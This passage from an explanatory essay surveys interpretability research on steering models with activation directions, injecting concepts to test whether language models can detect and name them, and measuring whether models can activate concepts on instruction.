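Steering a colour can also fail. In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026), researchers tried to change the ink colour in CLIP's representation of Stroop images, which show colour words in coloured letters. They subtracted the average representation for the old colour, added the average for the new one, and compared the result with CLIP's representations of the colour names. Only 36.67% of these changes moved the representation towards the new colour, and the average shift was almost zero. The directions for the written words were stronger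 and easier to separate than those for ink colours.

That agrees with CLIP's tendency to follow the written word in the earlier Stroop test. The researchers also changed CLIP's final summary of the whole image, whereas Savietto and colleagues changed the separate parts of the image before a language model had used them. CLIP's summary may retain too little information about the ink colour for a swap to work.

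### What does a successful intervention prove?

If a model reports purple after researchers activate a direction inside it, the intervention affected the report. It is harder to show that the direction has the same role when the model is shown something purple.

Any large change to the activations might disturb the model enough to alter its answer. To rule this out, researchers apply a random direction of the same length. If the purple direction produces the answer "purple" in 85% of trials and random directions do so in 2%, the size of the change can't explain the difference. The J-lens experiment used a more demanding version of this test that compared changes of equal size that all came from the same concept.

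High accuracy at detecting a concept doesn't show that a direction has any effect. The colour probes of Savietto and colleagues were right on at least 99.6% of test images, yet in two of the three models their directions almost never changed the reported colour. In Yap's study, probes in the same layer for eagerness to use tools and for willingness to take risks each explained about 79% of the variation in the examples. Adding the tool-use direction made the model use more tools, but adding the risk direction only made it do less, at every strength.

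An intervention can also work by a route the model doesn't normally use. Suppose the toy network has another unit, M, which is 0 for every pixel, and that S now computes max(0, 10N + 10M − 2). Clamping M to 0.3 makes the network print "purple", just as clamping N does, even though M plays no part in how the network recognises purple pixels. Ablation distinguishes the two units, because holding N at 0 stops the network from recognising them, whereas holding M at 0 changes nothing.

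Ablation can also miss units that the network uses. If two units can each do the whole job, removing only one has no effect. This may explain the windows that remained in the GAN's bedrooms. It therefore helps to block particular routes as well, as Anthropic's researchers did when they held the J-lens directions at their original values.

Interventions may also push activations far beyond their normal range. N can never exceed 1.0 for a real pixel, so S never exceeds 8. Clamping N to 5 would raise S to 48, and the later layers' response to that value would be poor evidence of how they respond to purple. Researchers can solve this by comparing the altered activations with natural ones. Harada and Hamada took their values from the range they had observed, and Savietto and colleagues used the amount of colour already in the picture for their swaps.

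*Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) used pairs of images that differ in one concept, measured how far that difference shifts the model's activations, and added a shift of the same size. It then checked whether the model named the concept, how close the model's text was to the concept in meaning, and how much the intervention raised the concept's score inside the model. The last measure can detect an effect too weak to change the answer.

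Even changing one direction by a realistic amount can produce an unnatural state, because the new value may be inconsistent with the rest of the activations. This happened in the toy network when clamping N made it conflict with the green path.

Finally, the intervention may change more than the labelled concept. Yap tested directions for five traits, including persistence and deference, and found that all five mainly affected how much the model acted on its own or left things to the user. Someone who tested only one direction could easily have believed that it was specific to its trait. For purple, a good check would include questions about the object's shape, the colours of other objects and unrelated facts. The third shape in Savietto and colleagues' drawings served this purpose.

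### Which directions steer best?

A clear label on an SAE feature is a poor guide to how well the feature will steer a model. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models. They scored each SAE on how well descriptions of its features predicted which texts would activate them, and on how well those features steered the model.

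For steering, they used a benchmark called AxBench. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept (C), following the instruction (I) and reading fluently (F). The score is the harmonic mean:

steering score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer with ratings of 2, 1 and 1 scores 1.2. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a model that fills every answer with "purple purple purple" scores 0. Wang and colleagues tried six strengths for each feature, used half of the instructions to pick the best one, and measured the score on the other half.

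The two rankings of the SAEs agreed only weakly, with a correlation of 0.30, which on this measure means the SAE with the better descriptions also steered better in about 65% of pairs. The researchers then chose features by how much amplifying them changed the model's probabilities for the next word. This raised steering scores by an average of 52.5% over the best earlier selection method. Among these features, the correlation between clear descriptions and steering disappeared.

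For visual concepts, the colour experiments favour averages over ordinary probes. As a compromise, Savietto and colleagues also tried keeping only the parts of the probe directions that fit a simple pattern of separate colours and shapes. This raised success with photographs to 32.2% in Qwen and to 92.0% in InternVL, where it beat the averages. In Gemma it reached only 16.3%, far below the averages. The averages were the most reliable method, but no method was best everywhere.

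Asking a language model to talk about purple usually works better than steering it toward the concept. AxBench (2025) found that steering was still far behind simple prompts. Steering is useful in this field because it can activate a concept that the prompt doesn't mention.

### Models that return to the topic

Models sometimes correct themselves while they are being steered. McKenzie and colleagues asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering each one towards an unrelated SAE feature. In one trial, they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probability and steered it towards a feature for body positions. It began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake, started again and gave a mostly sensible explanation of probability. A language model judging the answers scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.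 The steering was active throughout, and the second attempt still contained a stray reference to a law of optics.

Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. The four smaller models restarted successfully in fewer than 1% of answers. The researchers saw no restarts in 7,892 unsteered answers. They counted only restarts that the model announced in words, so they would have missed any silent recovery. Restarts were most common at moderate steering strengths. Weak steering left little to correct, and strong steering made the text too incoherent to recover.

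The model might have been reacting only to the off-topic text already in its answer. To test this, the researchers gave the unsteered model an answer that had already gone off topic to continue. It corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those corrections succeeded. The steered model corrected itself in only 2% to 3% of cases, and about 50% of those corrections succeeded. Whether the model restarts therefore seems to depend largely on the text, and steering makes recovery less likely.

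It is harder to explain in this way why the model stays on topic afterwards. The researchers compared what a steered model wrote after correcting itself with what it wrote, still steered, after they supplied an on-topic beginning of the same length. The improvement was 2.1 times as large after the model's own correction, so the on-topic words already in the text could explain only about half of the recovery.

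McKenzie and colleagues also looked for features involved in the corrections, and found 26 that responded differently to on-topic and off-topic answers. Holding these at zero lowered the share of answers with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5%, while zeroing random features did not lower it. Telling the model to stop and get back on track if it went off topic raised the share to 31.7%. Training the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on artificial examples of self-correction also made it restart more often, but its restarts were no more successful than before.

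## Can a model recognise which of its own concepts has been switched on?

The steered Llama model that broke off and started again could have noticed the problem by reading its own off-topic text. mAIry identifies the purple node within itself, without such a clue. To test whether real models can do anything similar, researchers switch on a concept inside a model, ask the model whether it notices anything, and count only answers it could not have worked out from its own words.

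### Injecting a concept and asking about it

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) introduced this method, concept injection, at Anthropic. Lindsey chose 50 words, including "bread", "sadness" and "silver", and computed a direction for each from "Tell me about" prompts. The model first read that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so in half of the trials. It then had to say whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. In the injection trials, Lindsey added one of the directions to the residual stream from just before the question until the end of the answer.

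A second model graded the answers. A successful answer had to be coherent, report an injected thought, and name the right concept, and the report could not come after the name. In one failed trial, the model denied detecting anything, mentioned amphitheaters, remarked that this was odd, and changed its answer. It could have inferred the injection from the word it had already written.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, roughly two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Weak injections usually led to a plain denial. When Lindsey injected "ocean", the model denied noticing anything, then added that the ocean remained calm. Strong injections could make it lose track of the question, and with "dust" it described a faint speck of dust as if it had seen one.

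Naming the concept is weak evidence by itself that a model has recognised it. If researchers steer a model towards "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may start with "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" only because steering has made that word likely. This doesn't as easily explain why a model says yes when asked whether a thought has been injected, because the direction for "bread", for example, has no obvious connection with the idea of injection. Lindsey infers that the model must register something about its own state before it says yes, but he acknowledges that the experiments don't show this directly.

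Lindsey also tested simpler explanations. To check whether the injections made the model answer yes to everything, he repeated them with 20 unrelated questions whose answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The share of yes answers didn't rise. The model detected no random directions until they were as long as a concept direction at strength 8, and then it reported only 9 out of 100. To check whether the model answered yes only because this let it discuss the concept, he let it discuss a concept of its choice after answering no. It still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

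The explanation in the prompt mattered a great deal. When Lindsey left it out and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested it had recognised the injection.

### Detecting a change without knowing its content

The toy network can show how detecting an injection differs from naming it. When we clamped N over a grey pixel, the network named the colour without registering that anything was wrong. To detect the clamp, it can use the conflict with the green path. Because R + B is at most 2, no pixel can raise N above 1 − 2G, or above 0 when G is more than 0.5. We can therefore add two units:

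limit = max(0, 1 − 2G)  alarm = max(0, N − limit)

| Situation | G | Limit | N | Alarm | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purple pixel | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | "purple" |
| Grey pixel, N clamped to 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | "purple" |
| Grey pixel, three lowest units set to purple | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | "purple" |

The alarm stays at 0 for every real pixel. If the network had similar units for orange and yellow, one alarm could add up all the mismatches. It would then show that someone had tampered with a colour, but not which one. As the last row shows, no such alarm can detect when someone sets the lowest units, because this creates no conflict.

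In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue that large language models have an alarm of this general kind. They repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, two of the largest open models. Neither model reported an injection in the control trials. At the best layer for detection, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its usable answers, but it did not name the right concept more than 13.9% of the time at any layer. When it named a wrong one, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. If the model had partial access to the content, we would expect near misses, such as "cake" for "bread".

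Lederman and Mahowald also tried stopping the injection just before Qwen began to answer. Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in the later layers. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, whereas right ones came after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. Both results suggest that the right name comes from continued injection, which takes a while to overcome Qwen's tendency to say "apple".

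Steering alone does not seem to explain how Gemma 3 27B, a Google model that takes images and text, names injected concepts. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) injected 150 concepts that are easy to picture, such as "dog", while the model looked at a plain grey image. When they asked about injected thoughts, the model reported one and gave the exact word in 31.3% of trials. When they used the same injection but asked only for the first word that came to mind, it gave the exact word in 3.3%. Four other models showed no such advantage, and a fifth didn't follow the second prompt. The question about thoughts evidently helped Gemma find the word, although it may simply have directed the model towards whatever was unusually active.

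### Does injection simply make "yes" more likely?

Lindsey's control counted yes answers, which can hide a general push towards "yes". A language model gives each possible next word a score. If "yes" and "no" are the only options, then

probability of "yes" = σ(score for "yes" − score for "no")

Suppose the gap between the scores is −10 for "Is the Earth flat?" and −2 for the question about injected thoughts, and an injection raises both gaps by 3. The probability of saying that the Earth is flat rises from 0.005% to 0.09%, too small a change to notice by counting answers. The probability of reporting an injected thought rises from 12% to 73%.

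Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, therefore measured the gaps themselves in Llama 3.1 8B. At the first layer and the highest strength, an injection raised the gap by 3.19 for the question about injected thoughts and by 3.22 for factual questions whose answer is no. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999, so this model's yes answers were no evidence of detection. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about the same model, but allows that much larger models may not have this problem.

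*Introspection or entropy?*, an analysis of 14 open models, proposes that injections make models less certain, which shrinks the gap between "yes" and "no" whichever answer the model favoured. On questions whose answer is obviously "no", the model then moves towards "yes", and on questions whose answer is obviously "yes", such as whether the Earth is round, it tends to move towards "no". Once the model has said that it detects a thought, the steering leads it to name the injected concept. On average, injections shifted answers to the detection question no more than answers to the factual questions, although individual models differed widely in both directions.

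A second test in the same analysis asked each model about a named concept, such as oceans, while injecting either that concept or an unrelated one. No model leaned significantly more towards "yes" when the injected concept matched the named one.

This is strong evidence that these models didn't recognise what had been injected. It is weaker evidence that they detected nothing, because a mechanism that responds to any injection, whatever the concept, would give the same result. Shrinking the gap can at most make "yes" and "no" equally likely. Pooling results over many layers and strengths could also hide an ability that exists only in a narrow range. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found that none of Gemma's reports were correct when they injected at layer 21, but 38% were correct at layer 37.

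Lederman and Mahowald used control questions that resembled the original more closely. In 29% of its usable answers at one setting, Qwen reported feeling as though it had hands. At many layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. It answered yes clearly more often to the question about its own state at only some layers, and the researchers base their argument on those layers.

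Questions that don't call for a yes or no avoid the problem. Hahami and colleagues gave their Llama model ten sentences, injected a concept at the tokens of one, and asked which sentence had received the injection. The model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. When they injected a concept at two sentences with different strengths, it picked the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Both abilities disappeared when the injection came after the early layers. The model could therefore use information about where and how strongly its activations had changed, even though it had failed the yes-or-no test.

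In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) made the task harder by also allowing the answer "none". Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters picked the correct token position out of ten in 44% to 66% of injection trials, and correctly answered "none" in 63% to 89% of trials without an injection. They did worse than chance when the researchers injected random directions of the same length. The researchers had kept only the 300 concepts that worked best in earlier trials, so the scores would probably be lower for an arbitrary concept.

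### How an injection can silence a default "no"

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how an injected concept leads Gemma 3 27B to report one. They found that features in later layers, which they call gates, promote the answer "no" by default when the model is asked whether it detects an injection. Features in earlier layers, which they call evidence carriers, respond to the injected direction and suppress the gates. There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, each responding most strongly to particular directions, so removing a few makes little difference.

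The leading gate is most active when there is no injection. Its activation falls when researchers add a concept direction and also when they subtract it. A single unit cannot respond in this way to the strength s of an injection, because its output can only rise or only fall as s increases. But two carriers and a gate can do it:

c₁ = max(0, s)  c₂ = max(0, −s)  gate = max(0, 3 − c₁ − c₂)

The gate is at 3 without an injection and at 1 with an injection of strength 2 or −2. If the model says "no" only when the gate is above 2, it will report both injections. Macar and colleagues saw this pattern when they took pairs of easily detected concepts and injected the difference between the two directions, then its opposite. The model detected both in 23.3% of pairs. This would be impossible if detection depended on a single direction that promotes "yes".

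To test whether the gates matter, the researchers injected concepts while holding the leading gates at the values they have without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They then tested naming separately by writing the start of the model's answer, including the claim that it had detected a thought. With the gates held the same way, the model still named the right concept in 46.2% of trials, down from 57.7%. The gates are therefore much more important for detecting an injection than for naming it.

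Zou and colleagues found a similar division in their position task. A group of 32 attention heads, which move information between tokens, influenced whether a model reported any position, and one or two heads in a later layer helped select which one. When they redirected those later heads to a different position, that position became the most common answer. But Macar and colleagues found no single attention head that mattered much in Gemma 3 27B, so the two tasks may rely on different mechanisms.

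The default "no" comes largely from the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before that training, Gemma reported an injection in 42.3% of trials that had none, about as often as in trials that had one. OLMo 3.1 32B, which has public versions from each stage of training, still couldn't tell the two kinds of trial apart after learning from example answers alone. It gained that ability when it was trained on pairs of better and worse answers.

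Anthropic's J-lens research also suggests that later training adds some monitoring of the model's own behaviour. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a case where researchers wrote part of an assistant's answer so that the assistant acted against its usual preferences. The J-lens then showed the word "BUT" inside the model.

The J-lens swaps described earlier are more relevant to naming a concept than to detecting it. They changed what a model said it was thinking of, but the experimenters didn't ask the model whether it noticed the swap. Macar and colleagues did, however, find a link between the two abilities. The main direction separating easily detected concepts from missed ones also tracks how strongly a concept's direction promotes that concept's name, with a correlation of 0.61.

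### Bringing out what the model does not report

A model can carry information about an injection and still deny that the injection happened. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed an earlier message and a fixed reply. They removed the injection before asking about it, so the model had to rely on stored results from those earlier tokens.

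With a plain prompt, the average probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The researchers then added a document explaining how a transformer could access its earlier states, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability rose to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. The logit lens showed much stronger signals a few layers before the output, but the last layers weakened them.

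The model also carried some information about which concept had been switched on. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave it a numbered list of nine concepts and read its choice from a late layer. With the best prompt, it identified programming 99.9% of the time and death 89%, but it never identified cats or bread. Lederman and Mahowald object that such readings show only that the effects of steering persist, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limitation.

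The prompt also had strange effects. Asking vaguely whether any concept seemed particularly salient worked better than describing the injection accurately, and it worked best alongside meaningless filler text. In Llama 3.3 70B, the informative document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. The rise to 39.9% in Qwen is therefore good evidence of a hidden signal, but a poor measure of how well models in general can detect injections.

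Changing the model itself can have an even larger effect. When Macar and colleagues removed a direction in Gemma linked to refusing requests, the detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while the false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. This suggests that training models to refuse also makes them deny having internal states.

They also trained a single vector on injections of 400 concepts to improve the model's reports. The vector was the same whichever concept they injected. On 100 new concepts, it raised detection by 74.7 percentage points and correct reports of the concept by 54.7 points, with no false alarms. Since the vector contained no information about which concept was present in a given trial, the model must already have had much of the necessary machinery.

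Rivera's *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) instead trained the weights of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to make it report injections. The model then correctly reported a thought about a volcano, a concept absent from that training. According to Macar and colleagues, later work by Rivera and Africa reached up to 95.5% detection and 71.2% correct naming on new concepts, again without false alarms, but the training also made the models worse at refusing requests. Success on new concepts rules out simple memorisation of the training examples, but Hahami and colleagues warn that a trained model may have learned a shortcut that produces the right report without access to the state it describes.

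### Would the model think purple or see it?

A model could name a perceptual concept that researchers injected but be wrong about where it came from. Lindsey found that Claude models could copy a sentence correctly and also name a concept injected at the same tokens, so the injection didn't have to replace what they read. Images were more difficult.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked what the main object in the picture was, whether there was an injected thought, and what the thought was. When the image was grey, a stronger injection made Gemma 3 27B more likely to mistake the injected concept for part of the picture. With a weak injection, it never listed the concept as something it saw, but it did so in 22.7% of trials when the strength was doubled and in 51% when it was quadrupled.

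Real objects in the picture also interfered. By a slightly looser standard for matching words, Gemma correctly reported the injected thought in 34.7% of trials with a grey image, but in only 2.7% when the image showed something else. With a reworded prompt, it falsely reported injected thoughts for 93% of ordinary pictures when nothing had been injected, such as "temptation" for a picture of an apple.

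The researchers also injected concepts at the token positions that carry the image. After one injection, Gemma described pizzas in a photograph of a zebra. When the researchers asked for ordinary captions, up to 87% mentioned the injected object. This resembles the last row of the toy table, where changing the early stages left nothing to trigger the alarm. A mAIry that triggered its lower-level neurons might therefore report a purple flower in front of it and fail to detect that the purple came from inside its own network.

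### Could a model find the unit itself?

mAIry knows which node stands for purple. The models in these experiments name a concept, pick out a position in the text or compare two strengths. None of them had to say which layer or neurons carried the change, and the researchers themselves found the best layer only by trying many.

A model that can report the position of a disturbance may not be able to report its layer. The ten sentences were numbered in the prompt, so the model could connect a disturbance with a label it had read. The prompt had no such labels for the model's layers and neurons. In the toy network, later units receive the value 0.3 from N, but that value doesn't identify N as its source.

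There is also some evidence that models cannot tell what kind of change they have undergone. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected a concept into Qwen's activations but told it that they had altered its weights. Its answers were about as accurate as when they described the method correctly. They also cite work by Singh and colleagues, in which models that reported injections could not reliably distinguish these injections from matching changes to the input.

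Researchers could try to train this ability by injecting concepts at different layers and rewarding the model for naming the right layer. Success on new concepts would be a step towards locating a unit, although a direction spread over thousands of neurons has no single location. Without such training, mAIry might recognise by introspection that the active concept is purple, but it would have to search its wiring diagram, as an engineer would, to find the node.

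## Can a model activate a concept inside itself when told to?

In the injection experiments, researchers activated a concept and the model only had to detect it. mAIry also has to activate the concept. The most direct way to test whether a language model can do this is to tell it to think about aquariums while it writes about something else, then check its activations for the concept of aquariums.

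### Thinking about aquariums while copying a sentence

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which introduced concept injection, also tests whether models can activate a concept when told to. Lindsey gave nine Claude models a sentence to copy and told them to think about an unrelated word while they wrote it. The prompt made clear that they didn't have to write anything related to the word. In a comparison prompt, he told them not to think about it. The models were supposed to write the same sentence either way, so any sign of the instruction had to be in their activations.

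For each token of the copied sentence, he compared the residual stream h with the word's concept direction v, which came from the usual "Tell me about" prompts. The measure was

cosine similarity = (h · v) / (length of h × length of v)

The measure of alignment between the activations and the concept direction is 1 if they point in exactly the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Comparing the activations with directions for unrelated words showed which values to expect by chance.

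When Claude Opus 4.1 was told to think about aquariums, its activations about two-thirds of the way through the model aligned with the direction for "aquariums", most strongly on certain tokens. When it was told not to think about them, the similarity was lower but still slightly above zero. The gap between the two instructions varied considerably with the sentence and the word, but all the models had one, whatever their general ability.

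Promising the model a reward for thinking about aquariums had almost the same effect as telling it to. But when the prompt only mentioned aquariums in a remark, such as that the user often or rarely thinks about them, the difference between the positive and negative versions was much smaller or absent. The models were therefore responding to more than a "not" near the word.

In Opus 4 and 4.1, the concept faded to its baseline level by the final layer, so it had practically no effect on what the model wrote. In some other Claude models, it was still present in the final layer. Lindsey suggests that the concept fades because a more capable model is more certain of its next word, and the representation of that word overwhelms everything else in the last layers.

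An independent replication tested 14 open models from three families, ranging from 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. All of them, including the smallest, represented the word more strongly when told to think about it, and the size of this difference had no clear relation to model size. The difference appeared mostly in the second half of the layers. Fading was clearest in the two largest Qwen models. In a smaller one, it depended on the word, with "mirrors" fading by the final layer but not "denim". The replication found no clear link between the layer where a model became confident of its next word and the layer where the concept faded, which counts against Lindsey's suggestion.

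Another replication, on Gemma 3 27B, combined 50 words with 50 sentences and added prompts that never mentioned the word. When told to think about the word, the model failed to copy the sentence exactly in 712 of the 2,500 combinations, usually because it worked the word into the sentence. When told not to think about the word, it failed only 4 times. The analysis had to drop the failed copies, which may have included some of the strongest effects. In the remaining trials, Gemma's activations were almost the same when it was told not to think about a word as when the prompt never mentioned it.

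The gap in Gemma was small compared with the ordinary variation between unrelated words, but this seems partly due to how it was measured. The replication also used a decoder, a second model trained to describe an activation in words. A language model then rated how clearly each description referred to the concept, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 54.4 when Gemma was told to think about the concept, 1.2 when it was told to avoid it, and 0.04 when the prompt never mentioned it. For the word "blood", one description mentioned a crimson stain, although Gemma was copying a sentence about a sunset.

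### Citrus fruit and silent arithmetic

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a version of the experiment with the J-lens, which shows the words an activation makes the model more likely to say. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. In the middle of "crookedly", the top word in a range of layers was "orange", and "lemon" sometimes ranked highly too. Other layers showed "fruit", "imagine", "thinking" and "focused". In the last few layers, the readout switched to "edly", the text the model was about to write.

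When the prompt told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, the J-lens showed "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine" in later layers, and then "seven". In a third task, the model had to count the characters in each line of a text without writing anything. At the end of a line with 40 characters, the J-lens showed "forty", along with nearby numbers such as 39 and 41.

Anthropic's researchers then measured how often the target became the top word at any layer and position. This almost never happened without an instruction, but it happened in a substantial share of trials with an instruction to think about the target, and more often in larger models. When the prompt called the target irrelevant to the task, the rate was much lower but still above zero. The researchers compare this with the white bear effect in people, who think of a white bear more often after someone tells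 them not to.

Further tests with different wordings weaken the case for control. Merely mentioning a category or an arithmetic expression brought up the target in most trials, and explicitly telling the model to focus on it raised the rate only a little. So the "seven" in the arithmetic example is good evidence that the model calculated silently, but poor evidence that it did so because the prompt told it to. Forbidding the thought barely changed the rate compared with a mention. Only calling the concept irrelevant brought the rate well below that of a mention, which suggests that these models have more control over lowering a concept's activation than over raising it.

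This result looks different from Gemma's, where the instruction not to think about a word did work. However, both the models and the measures differ. The J-lens count includes a trial if the target ranks first even once, while the Gemma results are averages over all the tokens in the sentence. A concept that appears at only one token would count fully in the J-lens results but hardly affect the Gemma average.

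A model can also hold two things at once. When Sonnet 4.5 had to concentrate on both citrus fruits and farm animals, words for both appeared at the same token about as often as expected by chance. But a concept and an arithmetic problem interfered with each other. At tokens where one appeared, the other appeared only 9% of the time, compared with 29% expected by chance. The answer to the problem reached the top five words in 95% of trials when it was the only task, but in 72% when the model also had to hold a concept.

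A model may react internally when it fails to suppress a concept. The researchers told the model not to think about 40 things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and with this wording the forbidden concept appeared in nearly every trial. A word beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93% of trials, and the word "damn" in 82%. Neither appeared when the prompt told the model to think about the same things. Before the model was trained as an assistant, these words appeared much less often, in 17% and 30% of trials respectively. They look like a reaction to having failed, but they could also be a reaction to the instruction itself, and the researchers didn't separate the two.

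### Imagining Python and seeing Python

For mAIry, it matters whether an instruction can activate more than a word the model might say. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests this with properties of text. In one example, the model read JavaScript code with an instruction to imagine it was written in Python. The other examples asked it to imagine that a present-tense sentence was in the past tense, that a noun was a verb, or that a lowercase word was in capitals.

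The researchers took two measurements while the model read each text. The first was how strongly the J-lens showed the name of the imagined property, such as "python". The second used a probe, built by taking the difference between the model's mean activations on texts that actually had the property and texts that didn't, then removing the part that J-lens directions could reproduce. For Python, this probe measured how the model represents real Python code, separately from its readiness to output the word "Python".

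| What the model received | Name of the property in the J-lens | Rest of the property's representation |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to imagine the property | Rose by several standard deviations | Stayed within about one standard deviation |
| Text that really had the property | Rose in some categories but not others | Rose by three to six standard deviations |

The instruction therefore made the word available without making the model represent the code as Python. Conversely, a real past-tense sentence moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, but "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking.

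If colours work the same way, a model told to imagine purple while looking at a grey square could have the word "purple" ready but lack most of the activity that a purple square would cause. However, the experiment is not a close match, because it used no colours or pictures and each text already had a property that conflicted with the imagined one. It would be a problem if an instruction could make a model misread JavaScript as Python. With no code in front of it, the model might find it easier to activate the concept of Python.

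The result also means that in the experiments with "Tell me about" directions, a higher reading for "aquariums" doesn't show that the whole pattern for aquariums is active. J-lens directions account for only 6–7% of the variance of a "Tell me about" direction. Suppose the direction has length 1 and an instruction adds only its verbalizable part, which has 6.5% of the squared length. The reading along the whole direction still rises by 0.065, even though the part with the other 93.5% of the squared length is missing.

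Anthropic's researchers suggest that words may have this special position because the models they studied can act only by producing tokens, which makes it convenient to keep intermediate results in a form close to words. If this is right, a model that can also generate images might develop a visual counterpart, and an instruction to imagine purple could activate something closer to a picture.

### How precise is the control?

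Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, turned the copying task into a benchmark and ran it on 25 open models with 4 to 744 billion parameters. They used 50 sentences and ten concepts, such as bread. Instead of cosine similarity, they measured the projection onto the concept direction:

projection = length of the activations × cosine similarity

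An instruction can raise the cosine similarity without changing the projection. If the cosine similarity rises from 0.020 to 0.025 but the activations shrink from length 100 to length 80, the projection is 2 both times. Something similar happened in the later layers of Gemma 3 27B. When the prompt told the model not to think about a concept, the cosine similarity stayed above its usual level, but the activations became shorter, which brought the projection back towards normal.

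The benchmark has six measures. The basic one compares readings with and without the instruction to think about a concept:

d′ = (mean with the instruction − mean without it) / (standard deviation without it)

If the reading without an instruction averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2 across sentences, and the instruction raises it to 38, then d′ is 14. Four other measures use the same kind of scale, and the measure of strength is a rank correlation. The table gives the results for the highest-scoring model, for Gemma 3 27B, and for one of the two lowest-scoring models.

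| What the model has to do | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the concept above its usual level | 13.96 | 6.08 | 0.83 |
| Push it below its usual level | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Follow four levels of strength in order (at most 1) | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| Raise it only in one part of the sentence | 4.82 | 3.44 | 0.18 |
| Raise it on every type of word (score for the weakest type) | 3.42 | 1.78 | −0.11 |
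| Raise it only at one layer | 0.027 | 0.034 | −0.002 |
| Combined score | 0.538 | 0.351 | 0.072 |

To combine the measures, Kowalski and colleagues convert each to a number p, which is 0.5 for no control and 1 for full control. They then take the geometric mean:

G = (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆)^(1/6)  S = 2G − 1

Three of the measures define "full control" as slightly more than the best model achieved, so S partly reflects how the models compare with each other. No model could target a layer, and a model with p = 0.5 on that measure can't get an S above 0.78 even if it is perfect at everything else. If it also can't push a concept below its usual level, the limit is 0.59. Llama's 0.538 is therefore close to the highest score possible without those two abilities.

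Scores ranged from 0.059 to 0.538 and were unrelated to model size. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smaller and weaker models, scored highest, and within most families the newer models tended to score lower. Kowalski and colleagues suggest that training models to reason might reduce this kind of control, or that the control might have moved into forms that a single direction captures poorly, such as the J-lens directions. The second possibility would fit the Claude results, where the J-lens effect grew with model size, but nobody has compared the two measures on the same models.

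Most models controlled the strength surprisingly well. When the prompt told them to think about the concept at intensity 1, 2, 3 or 4 out of 4, the projection rose in the right order. Telling them to think "intensely" was less reliable. The score depends only on the order, so a model can get a perfect score even if level 4 is barely stronger than level 1.

Control over timing was weaker. The models were told to think about the concept only at the beginning of the sentence, once in the middle, or only at the end. All three instructions shifted the concept towards the right part of the sentence, but the instruction for the end worked most reliably. In Gemma 3 27B, the projection rose steeply through the last third of the sentence.

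The effect was also strongest on punctuation and on words such as "the". Kowalski and colleagues suggest that the model has spare capacity at these tokens because they require little information. The separate Gemma replication points to another explanation, since its strongest effects came after words such as "the" and "of", where the concept could plausibly come next. For example, "blood" could follow "They watched the", but is unlikely to follow "They watched the sunset". The experiments may therefore partly measure a suppressed tendency to write the word.

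The models could make a concept more or less active, but they couldn't choose the layer where this happened. When the prompt told them to think about the concept only at, say, layer 20 of 62, the concept was no stronger at that layer than when the prompt named any other layer. The design of a transformer makes this difficult, because whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there for all later layers unless one of them removes it, and a layer can't affect those before it. But mAIry would need this kind of control to set one particular node.

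Gemma 3 27B kept some control over a concept's activation while solving mathematical problems. It had to think about the concept while factorising polynomials at five levels of difficulty. As the problems became harder, its accuracy fell from 96% to 11% and the concept's activation declined slightly. At the hardest level, the activation was no longer clearly above zero. Thinking about the concept didn't make the answers less accurate.

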